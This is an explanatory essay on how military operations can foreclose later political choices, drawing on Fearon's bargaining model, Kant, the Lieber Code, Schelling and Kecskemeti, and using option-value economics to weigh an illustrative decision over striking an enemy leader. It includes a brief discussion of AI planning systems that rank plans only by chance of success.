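# Military operations that foreclose future political choices

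## How a military operation can remove a political choice

Governments use armed force to get political results, such as a restored border or a change of regime in a neighboring country, but military operations also change what those governments can do afterwards. An air strike that kills an enemy president removes a dangerous opponent, but it may also remove the only person who could have agreed to end the war. An occupying army that disbands the local police must keep order itself or let it break down. These effects can last for weeks or decades. Strategists disagree about when a government should avoid them and when it should seek them, and people who build military planning software now face the same problem.

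### Aims, objectives and what an operation leaves behind

A war aim is the political result a government fights for. Military writers often call it a political objective, which *Determining Political Objectives* (Vego, 2025) defines as an objective whose accomplishment would secure important national or alliance interests in some part of a theatre of war. A military objective is the task a government gives its armed forces to serve that aim. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the American aim was to restore Kuwait's territory and sovereignty, and the military objective was to drive out the Iraqi army. Vego (2024), in *Converting a Political- to a Military-Strategic Objective*, insists that the military objective must always be subordinate to the political one. In Vego's account, ending the enemy's organised resistance achieves a major part of what the government wants, but the rest depends on what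 happens after the fighting stops.

Knowing an operation's military objective is not enough to know its political aim. According to Vego, President Anwar Sadat sent Egyptian troops across the Suez Canal in October 1973 to create a crisis large enough to open the way to negotiations, not to win back the land Egypt had lost in 1967. An Egyptian staff officer who knew only the order to cross could have proposed steps that helped the crossing but ruined the chance of talks.

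The usual wartime division of labour between generals and diplomats makes that kind of mistake easier. Every act in war has to satisfy both political and military criteria, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Wars End*. Governments find this messy and are tempted to pass control to the generals at the start and back to the diplomats at the end. Nobody is then responsible, during the fighting, for asking which options the diplomats will have left. Vego also observes that politicians like to keep the freedom to adjust or abandon a course of action, whereas commanders prefer quick, clear decisions because delay can waste lives.

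An act forecloses a political outcome when it makes that outcome impossible, or much slower or harder to reach. Political optionality is the range of political outcomes that a particular government could still reach, including ones it does not yet want. In 1866, Prussia beat Austria in under six weeks and had no use for Austrian friendship that summer, but the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to keep it possible. King William I and his generals resisted moderate terms. Bismarck thought a triumphal march into Vienna would please the soldiers and serve no policy, and he advised the king to leave Austria's territory whole so as to "reserve the possibility of becoming friends again." The same peace let Prussia annex six northern members of the German Confederation, including Hanover. It therefore kept friendship with Austria possible but foreclosed several other outcomes, and Hanover's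 rulers lost their political options.

Foreclosure is a matter of degree, measured in practice by how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to restore what the operation removed. Army engineers can build a temporary bridge across a river in days, while a working tax office, with its records, trained clerks and a population used to paying, may take years to rebuild. When an operation kills a leader, the political outcome that depended on that leader may become possible again if a successor gains the same authority, so the measure is the delay before somebody can again speak for the other side. Whether the delay matters depends on when the government needs the outcome. For example, a successor who wins control after three years would not help a government that wants a ceasefire before winter.

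### The terms both sides would take

The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard explanation of why enemies can reach a settlement. War destroys lives and wealth, so for any war there should be some deal that would have left both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out this argument in simple arithmetic.

Suppose A and B both claim a province, and a number between 0 and 1 represents A's share. If they fight, the winner takes the whole province. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses equivalent to 0.1 of the province. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A would prefer any deal that gives it more than 0.5, while B would prefer any deal that gives A less than 0.7, since that leaves B more than 0.3. Both sides would therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7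 to war.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to further fighting. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2. Fighting would destroy a fifth of the province's value, which A and B could divide between them if they made a deal.

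The result depends on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, neither government likes gambling for its own sake. Third, the sides can divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

Victories and defeats move the range along the line. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range shifts to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A will no longer sign the split of 0.6 that it would have welcomed a month earlier. B would have to concede more, but a settlement is still possible. Raising the stakes narrows the range, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and both sides come to value the province twice as highly while the toll of fighting stays the same, each side's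 cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65.

Two sides can also fail to settle even when a bargaining range exists. Suppose B wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.7. It will then hold out for more than 0.6 of the province while A holds out for more than 0.5, and these demands add up to more than the whole province. Both sides have reasons to bluff about their strength, so talking may not correct the error. But the range is still available when B corrects its estimate, whether through fighting or otherwise. This differs from cases in which an operation has destroyed the possibility of a settlement.

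### Three ways of losing a settlement

Even when a bargaining range exists, peace requires someone on each side who can accept terms within it and someone who can make soldiers and officials comply. A settlement can therefore become impossible because nobody is left to agree to it, nobody is left to carry it out, or no terms are left that both sides could accept.

A decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill or capture an enemy's top leaders, threatens the enemy's ability to agree to a settlement. Suppose A's missiles kill B's president and cabinet the night before they would have accepted a deal at 0.6, and three surviving generals each claim the presidency. The range of acceptable deals has not changed, and any of the three might privately like this one, but none can accept it on B's behalf. How serious this is depends on how fast B can produce a recognised successor and on who died,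 since killing a leader who refused every offer could bring a settlement closer.

Destroying the enemy's institutions can prevent an agreement from being carried out. Suppose B's president survives and signs at 0.6, but A's bombing has wrecked the command posts and pay offices of B's army. The militias along the border either never receive the order to withdraw or see no reason to obey it, so the war continues even though the signature is valid.

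In ending a war, a counterpart is a person or body on the other side that can both agree to terms and make its own side keep them. These abilities are often divided, for example between a head of state who can agree to terms and an army staff that can enforce them, so an attacker who spares the head of state but destroys the staff still loses the counterpart. In a movement whose fighters obey one commander out of personal loyalty, that commander's death can remove both abilities. The commitment problem is different. It arises when a counterpart could keep a deal but will have good reason to break it later, and Powell (2006) traces it to large and rapid shifts in power.

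Annexation and atrocity can prevent a settlement by leaving no terms that both sides would prefer to war. The arithmetic above implies that such terms always exist as long as war has costs and the prize can be split, so one of those assumptions must fail. Fearon considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia disputed before their war of 1870, but doubts that many things are indivisible by nature. Princes once bought and sold land freely, and the United States purchased Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Nationalism made such trades much harder for domestic political reasons. Powell goes further than Fearon and argues that, in theory, even an indivisible prize does not rule out a settlement. But for a government seeking peace, a province that no politician dares to share is about as hard to divide as a throne.

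Annexation can remove the choice to return captured land. It turns a military line that a general can move into a national border, and a later government might lose power if it gave that border up. Germany took Alsace and Lorraine from France in the peace of 1871, and Vego notes that France never reconciled itself to the loss.

Atrocities make signing a settlement politically harmful for the victims' leaders. If A's soldiers massacre the people of a border town, B's president may still prefer giving A 0.6 of the province to more war, yet fall from office for agreeing to it. Fearon's model has no term for this penalty, but one can be added. If B's leaders face a political penalty worth 0.1 of the prize for signing anything with A, they need more than 0.4 of the province instead of 0.3, and the range of acceptable shares for A shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 leaves no acceptable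 split, even though neither army has gained or lost ground and A's chance of winning is unchanged.

These losses are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. If B has no leader to negotiate with, a new president solves that problem, but does not make B's public accept a deal it hates. Rebuilding an army staff takes money and years, perhaps with A's help. If no acceptable terms remain, the repair may have to wait for other leaders or another generation, and outsiders can do little to hurry it. One campaign can inflict several of these losses together, and then repairing one may not bring a settlement.

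### Aims that arrive after the plan

Losing a political choice can hurt a government because its aims may change during a war. The United States entered the Korean War in 1950 to restore South Korea, then sought to eliminate the North Korean regime, and by Vego's account returned to the aim of restoring the status quo only in May 1951, months after China intervened. In July 1953 the American-led command signed an armistice with the army of the regime it had set out to eliminate. Russia narrowed its aims in 2022 after failing to take Kyiv. Aims can also expand. Britain's aims in the First World War grew from early 1915 to accommodate those of its allies, with Constantinople promised to Russia and Austro-Hungarian land to Italy, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Great Britain and Ireland)*. In Somalia in the 1990s, a purely humanitarian objective widened into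 democratization, according to Dobbins (2003). The phrase "mission creep" entered American policy vocabulary after that operation, according to *Mission Creep* (2025). In the Iran war of 2026, reopening the Strait of Hormuz was a prime American goal by August but was not among the original goals, according to ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026).

It is harder to say how often governments revise their aims in this way. In *Characteristics of Successful Military Interventions*, a RAND Corporation briefing, Kavanagh and Frederick (2019) identified 492 political objectives across 145 American interventions between 1898 and 2016. That averages more than three per intervention, but a government can hold three aims from the first day, so the figure doesn't measure how often aims changed. Their evidence on duration is more telling. Of ten operations that they compared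 with expectations, nine ran longer than expected and the tenth had no expected end. Officials expected the war in Korea to last less than half a year and the war in Vietnam to last three years, but they lasted three and thirteen years respectively. The longer a war outlasts its plan, the more chances there are for its aims to change, and a government that changes them has to work with whatever the earlier operations left intact.

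This problem is especially clear with an AI planner, meaning an AI system that proposes, ranks or selects military courses of action. The planner needs a standard for ranking plans, and the one available at the time is the current objective. For example, it might compare two plans for silencing B's air defences within a week. One has an 81 percent chance of success but also destroys B's defence ministry. The other has an 80 percent chance and leaves the ministry intact. If the planner scores only the chance of success, it will rank the destructive plan higher, however large the political loss. A human staff officer with the same instructions might hesitate, sensing that somebody will need the ministry later. A planner built on a language model may have acquired similar caution from its training text, but the ranking rule does not guarantee it. The designers cannot solve this by listing the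 future aims the system should protect, because the government has not formed them yet.

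## The case for fighting in a way that leaves peace possible

A government at war may not know which terms it will want in two years, but can be fairly sure it will want the war to end. For this reason, a number of philosophers, lawyers and strategists since the eighteenth century have argued that an army should spare whatever a later peace will depend on, even where destroying it would help win the next battle. They disagree about what that is. Immanuel Kant thought it was trust between the two sides, while American strategists of the Cold War worried more about whether the enemy would still have a government that could give orders.

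### Trust, necessity and the white flag

Kant wrote *Perpetual Peace* (1795) as a draft treaty, which opens with six things that states must stop doing before a lasting peace is possible. The sixth article forbids "acts of hostility which would make mutual confidence in the subsequent peace impossible" and names the use of assassins and poisoners, the breach of a capitulation, and incitement to treason in the enemy state. The modern English version in Early Modern Texts' *Toward Perpetual Peace* introduces these as examples, so the ban could cover other acts that would destroy mutual confidence.

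Kant forbids methods such as assassination and breaking surrender terms because some trust in the enemy's character has to survive the fighting. Suppose a garrison surrenders on a promise of safe conduct and the victors shoot the prisoners. The next garrison will refuse to surrender, and the enemy's ministers will expect similar treatment if they sign a peace. Without any trust, Kant argues, nobody could conclude a peace and the war would become one of extermination. He also warns that a state that learns these methods in wartime will keep using them afterwards. Kant lets states carry out three of his six articles gradually, but this ban applies at once and in all circumstances, so a general could not excuse an assassination by showing that it would shorten the war.

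Most of Kant's examples involve treachery, but an openly declared air strike on an enemy president may not involve any. Whether his reasoning condemns the strike depends on how the president's colleagues react. If they conclude that anyone who comes forward to lead will be the next target, the attacker has destroyed the trust Kant wanted to protect.

The first official code of the laws of war limited what armies could justify by military necessity, the claim that an act is permitted because victory requires it. Francis Lieber, a German-born jurist, drafted the code for the Union armies in the American Civil War, and Abraham Lincoln's government issued it in 1863. Article 16 lists acts that necessity can never justify, including the use of poison, torture to extract confessions and the wanton devastation of a district. In the text that the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes,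 the article ends by excluding "any act of hostility which makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult."

Article 16 of the Lieber Code rules out hostile acts that make the return to peace "unnecessarily" difficult. If a commander could take a town equally well by cutting its supply road or burning its houses, the article rules out burning them. If only burning would work, the article gives much less protection. Lieber still accepted harsh warfare. Article 17 permits starving an enemy into submission, and in another passage, quoted in Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026), he argued that vigorous war is better for humanity because "sharp wars are brief". But Lieber's side was fighting to bring the Southern states back into one country, so it would have to live with the people it defeated.

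The Hague Regulations, an annex to the *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* (1907), give envoys an older and more specific protection. Under Article 32, an envoy whom one side authorises to talk to the other, and who comes forward under a white flag, is inviolable. So are the accompanying trumpeter or drummer, flag-bearer and interpreter. Under the next two articles, a commander need not receive every envoy, may stop an envoy from gathering intelligence, and may detain one who abuses the mission. An envoy who uses the position to commit treachery loses the protection.

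Article 32 therefore protects a messenger during a mission, but not the minister who sent the messenger or an official who negotiates by telephone through a third country. In *Killing Khamenei*, Usher (2026) reads the article more broadly. He treats Israel's killing of Ali Larijani in March 2026 as a violation, because Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, was then in indirect talks with Washington. Usher writes that the article protects "parliamentarians", but the treaty's word is *parlementaire*, which means the envoy with the white flag. He makes a stronger argument from custom, that the rule against killing an official one is negotiating with is among the oldest in war. The purpose of protecting envoys also supports him, because the protection achieves little if nobody is left to send one.

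### Somebody has to surrender

The strategic argument begins with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. If war continues policy by other means, policy has to govern the fighting throughout, including how it stops. Clausewitz saw that a war can continue after the enemy's army is destroyed and its country occupied, until its government asks for peace or its population submits. He also thought that an enemy will resist a small demand less than a large one (quoted in NDU Press, 2025). A government with modest aims therefore has an especially good reason to leave in place an enemy able to grant them.

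In *Strategic Surrender* (1958), Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, asked what the losing side contributes to its own surrender. Most of the book was a history of how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War, but news of it caused an uproar in Congress, where many took it for a plan to surrender the United States. A review by Amrine (1958), also titled *Strategic Surrender*, quotes the book's central definition of surrender, in which winner and loser "agree to dispense with a last round of fighting."

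Suppose that A has clearly won but that 100,000 of B's soldiers still hold a dozen fortified towns. Taking the towns by force would kill 10,000 people on A's side and 40,000 on B's. Both sides gain if B orders the garrisons to surrender, so A may offer something in return, such as better treatment for prisoners or a continuing role for B's officials. This is why Kecskemeti insisted that a beaten side still has bargaining power. When France surrendered in 1940, it kept partial sovereignty, and Germany avoided long final operations.

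But A can bargain for the order to surrender only with someone the garrisons will obey. Without such a person, it must persuade each town separately, and some commanders may hold out because they think others are still fighting. Kecskemeti raised this problem against the Allied demand for unconditional surrender. He argued that the demand, taken rigidly, meant never dealing with the enemy's rulers and waiting for them to fall, which could leave nobody with the authority to surrender. In Italy in 1943, the Allies did deal with the king and his new prime minister, Pietro Badoglio, because they wanted to use what remained of Italy's forces.

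A surviving authority can also serve its own ends, as Germany's did in the last weeks of the war. After Hitler's death, Admiral Karl Dönitz led a caretaker government with enough control to deliver a surrender, but he first used that control to stall. His troops surrendered readily to the British and Americans while fighting on against the Soviet army. Kecskemeti estimated that between two and a half and three million German soldiers and civilians escaped from the Soviet path. The western Allies could tolerate the delay, but it meant more days of fighting for the Soviet Union.

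The loser must also accept that it has lost. *Political Rationality in Ending War* (Kecskemeti, 1970) places the final stage of a war at the point where both sides agree to base the terms on the military outcome. They may not agree to this until long after the outcome is clear. By mid-1944 Germany could no longer win, as Tuck points out in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, but it fought until May 1945. The Korean War lasted three years, although within twelve months neither side had a chance of a clear victory. In both wars the governments had the authority to stop fighting but did not use it for a long time.

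### Somebody has to obey the threat

The economist Thomas Schelling extended the argument from surrender to the whole conduct of a war. "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force, which means taking something, from coercion, which means making the enemy hand it over. An army can seize a hill by brute force, but a ceasefire or an orderly withdrawal requires the enemy to act. Schelling compares coercion to a hold in unarmed combat that hurts only while the prisoner resists. A knockout blow would also disable the prisoner, but his captor would then have to carry him to jail.

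A threat works only if the person who receives it understands the demand, believes that giving in will stop the pain, still has something to lose, and controls the forces that would have to comply. Schelling notes in a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, that a threat fails against someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or "cannot control himself". Suppose A threatens to bomb B's power stations unless B's army leaves the disputed province by Friday. If A has already bombed them, the threat is empty. If A has killed the cabinet and jammed the army's radios, nobody can order the withdrawal, and A would have to drive the soldiers out by force.

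Schelling found an early version of this idea in Thucydides. Before the war between Sparta and Athens, King Archidamus of Sparta advised his side to treat Athenian farmland as a hostage, more valuable the better it was tended. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026) reproduces the speech and Schelling's discussion, which applies the same reasoning to cities in a nuclear war. American forces could threaten a Soviet city only while it stood, so nuclear planners had a reason to withhold some targets in order to keep the inhabitants under threat, rather than out of kindness.

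The American advance on Mexico City in August 1847 is Schelling's example of a victor trying to protect the enemy government. General Winfield Scott had lost more than a thousand men in a day, but according to History Moments (2018) he could easily have taken the city that night or the next morning. He halted outside it because he and the American envoy feared that an assault would scatter Mexico's officials, "leaving no one with whom to negotiate," according to a passage by Schelling in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026).

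Schelling considers the campaign a great success, but the halt failed. The Mexican leader, Santa Anna, used the truce to strengthen his defences, the talks broke down, and Scott took the city in September after costly battles at Molino del Rey and Chapultepec. Mexico's government then left the capital, and a new one at Querétaro made peace only in February 1848. Scott was right that he needed someone to sign a treaty, but he expected too much from waiting. The dispersal he feared may have delayed a settlement by months but did not prevent one.

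Schelling saw "a genuine dilemma" in whether to wreck an enemy government's control over its forces. Doing so may weaken their attacks, but it may also leave nobody able to stop them. He thought the answer depended on technical knowledge of the enemy's command system and war plans. If the enemy would certainly fire all its weapons as fast as it could, an attacker should destroy them at once. If the enemy would prefer to pause and negotiate, but would fire its weapons rather than lose them, an all-out attack would prompt it to fire. He leaned toward preserving the government because victors have usually wanted an authority that could withdraw its troops, account for its remaining forces and keep order at home, as the United States did when it dealt with Japan's emperor in 1945.

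### Opening moves that block the ending

Fred Iklé, another strategist who had worked at RAND, observed in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan their first moves in detail but give little thought to how those moves will affect how the war ends. In one of his main cases, the German naval staff calculated that submarines sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to sue for peace within five months. The staff worked out the tonnage with care but dismissed American entry into the war as too late to matter. In December 1916, President Woodrow Wilson had asked both sides to state their peace terms. Germany began the unrestricted campaign in February 1917. It did not force Britain to sue for peace, and by April it had turned the United States from a possible mediator into an enemy.

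Iklé also examined how a losing government argues about whether to stop fighting. A minister who proposes ending the war risks being called a traitor, while colleagues who ruin the country by fighting too long face no equally damaging label. Heavy losses at the front may strengthen the minister's case, but if the attacker bombs the capital while the minister is holding secret talks, the minister looks like a dupe and may lose office or worse. A military staff that measures progress only by counting destroyed tanks will miss how its attacks affect this debate.

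In *How do wars end*, Strachan (2026) finds that research on ending wars is still thinner than research on their causes. Micciche (2026) wants strategists to be as deeply involved in planning the peace as in planning the war, and ideally to start before the fighting begins.

### If the enemy will not deal, or uses the time

Leaving a counterpart alive helps only if that counterpart will eventually agree to terms, and some rulers never do. But Kecskemeti's account suggests that surrender rests on interest and needs no goodwill, so a ruler who refuses terms may accept them after losing an army. If the ruler still refuses, a functioning state may find a replacement. King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Benito Mussolini in July 1943, and Badoglio's government signed an armistice within six weeks. That was possible because Italy still had a king whom the army obeyed. The armistice did not bring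 peace to Italy because Badoglio could not enforce it, and German troops seized much of the country and disarmed most of the Italian army.

Germany produced no such replacement, and the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 failed. Critics of unconditional surrender answer that the Allies gave Germans little reason to try harder. HistoryNet reports that Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda chief, welcomed the demand because it left Germans no choice but to fight on with all their strength. His reaction is good evidence that the demand helped German propaganda, but it does little to show that Hitler would have accepted milder terms. The case for restraint is more convincing if it claims only that an attacker should preserve the offices and chains of command through which a successor could make peace, even when it has good reason to remove the person at the top.

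Restraint may also prolong the war, since leaders who can order a surrender can also organise a defence. Archidamus followed his own advice in 431 BC and lingered on the Athenian border, apparently hoping that Athens would yield while its land was still undamaged. According to Thucydides, the Athenians sent the Spartan herald away without hearing him and used the delay to bring their property inside the walls. Santa Anna likewise used Scott's truce to strengthen his defences.

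One answer is to distinguish the enemy's army from its government. An attacker can fight the army as hard as Lieber wanted while sparing the few people and communication lines that could order it to stop. This works less well when the same people and lines direct the fighting hour by hour. Intelligence officers then have to judge whether the enemy's forces would collapse without their leaders or keep fighting without orders, and they may have little evidence either way.

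Kant forbids assassination even where it would bring victory sooner, whereas Schelling weighs the enemy government's survival against military gains. Anyone drafting rules for an army has to choose between these approaches. Kant's ban is hard to argue away under the pressure of a campaign, but it names few acts. The reasoning of strategists such as Schelling covers many more, including attacks on ministries, telephone exchanges and whole cities, but an impatient commander can override it by predicting a quick victory, as the German naval staff did in 1917.

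## What an option is worth before anyone needs it

Kecskemeti and Schelling gave reasons to spare an enemy government, but no way to calculate how much military advantage an attacker should give up to do so. In the 1970s, economists developed a method for a civilian version of the problem. A government that floods a valley to build a dam gains electricity but can never get the valley back, and it may later find that the valley was worth more than it thought. The method calculates how much the government loses by flooding the valley before learning what it is worth.

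### A charge for acting too early

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, which usually justifies restricting it somewhat. Claude Henry published a related result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version of the argument. An owner can permanently develop a piece of land in either of two periods, and will learn at the start of the second whether the land is worth more developed or wild.

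Suppose the owner leaves the land wild for now. If the owner can wait for the facts before choosing, the result is the better use in every case. Without the facts, the owner has to pick the use that looks better on average. If *W* is the later value of the wild land, *D* is its value when developed, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

E[max(*W*, *D*)] ≥ max(E[*W*], E[*D*]).

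The left side can't be smaller than the right, because an owner who learns the facts can ignore them. The difference between the two sides is the quasi-option value, the extra value of delaying an irreversible act when the delay may bring useful information.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the value of keeping an option open as a shadow tax on development. An official who ignores what they could learn later will overrate building now, and subtracting the tax from the benefits of building corrects the error. Building can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility only reduces an act's benefits, which the official must still balance against its costs.

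### Strike now, or wait to learn the aim

Suppose A's air force has located B's leader. Killing the leader today is worth 10 to A, whatever aim A's government holds later. There is a 0.4 probability that within a month the government will want a settlement, and a living leader who could deliver one would then be worth 20. If the government's aim stays the same, a living leader is worth nothing.

A's staff first compares killing the leader with permanently sparing the leader. Sparing is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the strike looks better by 2.

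But the air force could also hold off for a month and decide once the government knows its aim. A delayed strike is worth only 7, since the leader may have moved to a deeper bunker by then. If the aim has not changed, A strikes and gets 7. If it has changed, A spares the leader and gets 20. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 20 = 4.2 + 8 = 12.2,

which beats striking now. Neither a late strike nor permanent restraint is as good as an immediate strike, but the freedom to choose between them is better, because A will use each only where it suits the aim.

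If A waited a month but still had to decide without knowing its aim, it would choose sparing the leader, worth 8, over a late strike, worth 7. Learning its aim raises the value of waiting from 8 to 12.2, so the value of learning, called the quasi-option value, is 4.2. Subtracting this from the value of an immediate strike leaves 5.8, which is less than the 8 from sparing the leader.

A gains only 2.2 by waiting, however, because its best alternative is the immediate strike, worth 10. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how this differs from the 4.2, which is what learning adds for someone who waits. The 2.2 is what someone who expects to learn gains by waiting instead of acting now. This second measure comes from the theory of real options, which treats a chance to invest like a financial option. Economists have sometimes confused the two. Fisher tried to prove them equivalent,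 and Mensink and Requate corrected the claim in 2005. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term in its title for the second measure.

Either measure leads to the right decision if the staff uses it properly. Under Traeger's rule for quasi-option value, A should strike now only if the strike's advantage over permanent restraint, here 2, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to strike later without learning anything. That second value is zero here because A would not strike later without new information. An analyst who has already calculated 12.2 should not add 4.2 to it, because that would count the value of learning twice.

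Better or worse estimates can reverse the answer. In each row below, one estimate changes and the others stay as they were.

| What A's staff must estimate | Figure in the example | Striking now is better if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a delayed strike | 7 | below about 3.3 |
| Chance that the aim changes | 0.4 | below about 0.23 |
| Worth of a living leader for a settlement | 20 | below 14.5 |
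| Chance that the government knows its aim in time | 1 | below about 0.48 |
| Expected harm from the leader during the wait | 0 | above 2.2 |

If the only drawback of delay is that A might not find the leader again, valuing a delayed strike at 7 implies a 70 percent chance of a second opportunity. A fleeting opportunity can justify an immediate strike, but in this example only if the chance of a second one is below about one in three.

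A staff that considers only killing the leader or sparing the leader for good will spare the leader only if the chance of a new aim is above 0.5. If the chance is between 0.23 and 0.5, the staff will order a strike that it should have postponed.

The OECD chapter points out that there is nothing to gain from delay if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. If A's cabinet is still arguing about its aim when the month ends, the wait was worth only 8, and A would have done better to strike at the start.

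### When nobody can list the future aims

The example assumes that A's staff can at least list the aims that might replace the current one. Real staffs often can't, as with the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, the economist David Kreps (1979) described a preference for open choices by studying how a person ranks menus when they will later pick one item from the menu they choose. For a government at war, the items could be political outcomes, and each operation would leave a different menu of outcomes within reach.

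In the usual theory of choice, a menu is exactly as good as its best item. A government that now prefers regime change to a settlement would gain nothing from keeping the settlement available. Kreps allows it to prefer a menu with both outcomes to a menu with either one alone. The government must be able to rank all the menus consistently, and its ranking must meet two further conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any shorter menu made by removing items from it.
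- If adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a longer menu that includes everything on the first one brings no gain either.

Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions, with a finite number of items, behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes. For each taste they find the best item on the menu, and then they add up the scores. If *U*(*z*, *s*) is the score of item *z* under taste *s*, the value of a menu *M* is

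*V*(*M*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max<sub>*z* in *M*</sub> *U*(*z*, *s*).

The strike example has this form. If A waits, its menu has two items, killing the leader late and sparing the leader, and its two possible aims correspond to tastes. Each item's score under an aim is its worth under that aim multiplied by the chance that A will have that aim. The late strike scores 4.2 under the old aim and 2.8 under the new one, while sparing the leader scores 0 and 8. A menu with only the late strike is therefore worth 7, and a menu with only sparing is worth 8. A menu with both is worth 4.2 + 8 = 12.2, because A can choose the better item under each aim.

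A third option is to drive the leader into exile, which scores 3 and 4. Exile adds nothing to the menu of two, because under each aim one of the other options scores higher. By the second condition, it also adds nothing to a longer menu that contains them both. But if A had already lost the option of sparing the leader, exile would raise the value of the remaining menu from 7 to 8.2. An option that looks redundant before an operation may therefore become valuable after it.

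The second condition also means that a menu should list outcomes, not people and institutions. Sparing B's leader may add nothing if B's army staff is gone, since nobody could enforce the leader's orders, but it may add a great deal if the staff survives. The leader would then add nothing to a short list but add value to a longer one that includes the staff, which breaks the condition. To use Kreps's theorem, a planner has to list the settlements that the leader and the staff make possible together.

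Kreps's result starts from a ranking of menus that the government already has and shows that some list of future tastes would fit it. It doesn't identify the tastes the government will actually have, so it can't help a cabinet decide whether it would rather keep a ministry or a port.

The ranking of menus doesn't identify the probabilities either. The score of 8 for sparing the leader could represent a 40 percent chance of needing a settlement worth 20 or an 80 percent chance of needing one worth 10, and the ranking would be the same. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes this criticism of the existing models and proposes observing how a person's choice of menu changes with outside information. For a government, that might mean asking which options it would give something up to keep if its army were losing, and which if its army were winning.

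The tastes in the formula may also differ from the ones the government later has. A cabinet can rank its menus consistently without imagining that it will need B's help to reopen a shipping lane. Nehring (1999) interprets a preference for flexibility as a sign that people expect contingencies they can't foresee. He extends the analysis to acts whose resulting menu depends on chance, as it does in most military operations. But a person can expect surprises without guessing which options will help. Economists can check whether people anticipated their tastes correctly by comparing the menus they chose with what they later picked, but a government can make that comparison only after it has carried out the operation.

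Without knowing what a government will prefer or how to weight the possible outcomes, an analyst can give little firm advice. If two operations achieve the same military result, and one leaves open every outcome the other does plus at least one more, the government loses nothing by choosing that one. Real plans are seldom this easy to compare. One may destroy B's defence ministry and spare its port while another does the reverse, so each leaves open outcomes that the other rules out. Even the rule for the simple case is open to dispute, because a government sometimes gains by giving up an option, for example to make a threat believable.

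### Bad guesses and dangerous delays

The 0.4 in the strike example is a guess, because governments don't change their war aims often enough under similar conditions for anyone to measure the rate. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* drops probabilities and assumes a decision-maker who chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Its results resemble the standard ones, but with important differences in size.

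In the strike example, that rule favours an immediate attack, because striking now yields 10 under either aim, while waiting could yield as little as 7. A different rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, favours waiting. If the aim stays the same, a government that waited gets 3 less than it could have, but if the aim changes, a government that struck gets 10 less. So cautious officials who refuse to guess a probability can still disagree about the strike, depending on which kind of mistake they most want to avoid.

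The standard argument also assumes that information arrives whether or not the government acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with cases in which only acting brings the information. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. The need to learn this way strengthens the case for some drilling, although a few exploratory wells may be enough. In war, A may have to kill B's leader to find out whether B's army would collapse without its leader, and no small trial is possible. With bombing, an air force can hit one power station and watch what happens before it hits twenty.

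A government can reconsider its own aims without killing anyone, so learning about them seems closer to the independent kind. But the strike could also change those aims. A success might encourage the government to demand more, while a living leader who offers talks might make a settlement more attractive. The probability of 0.4 would then depend on the choice it was meant to guide, so the staff would need a separate estimate for each course of action.

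Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where postponing controls avoids spending money that a government can't recover but lets irreversible warming continue. Suppose sparing B's leader for a month carries a 10 percent chance that the leader will complete a nuclear weapon, a loss of 30 for A. That expected loss of 3 lowers the value of waiting from 12.2 to 9.2, so A should strike now.

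Impatience can matter even when the enemy does not use the delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advantage of delay holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but not for decision-makers who are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. A cabinet that would fall after one bad month may be that unwilling.

The OECD chapter found few estimates of these option values, all from environmental policy, and they vary greatly. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of being able to wait and learn was more than 75 percent of the average amount people would pay for improvements. The Costa Rican result suggests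 that A's staff should first check whether B's leader would ever settle and could make the army obey. If not, the figure of 20 is wrong, and refining the probability of a new aim won't help.

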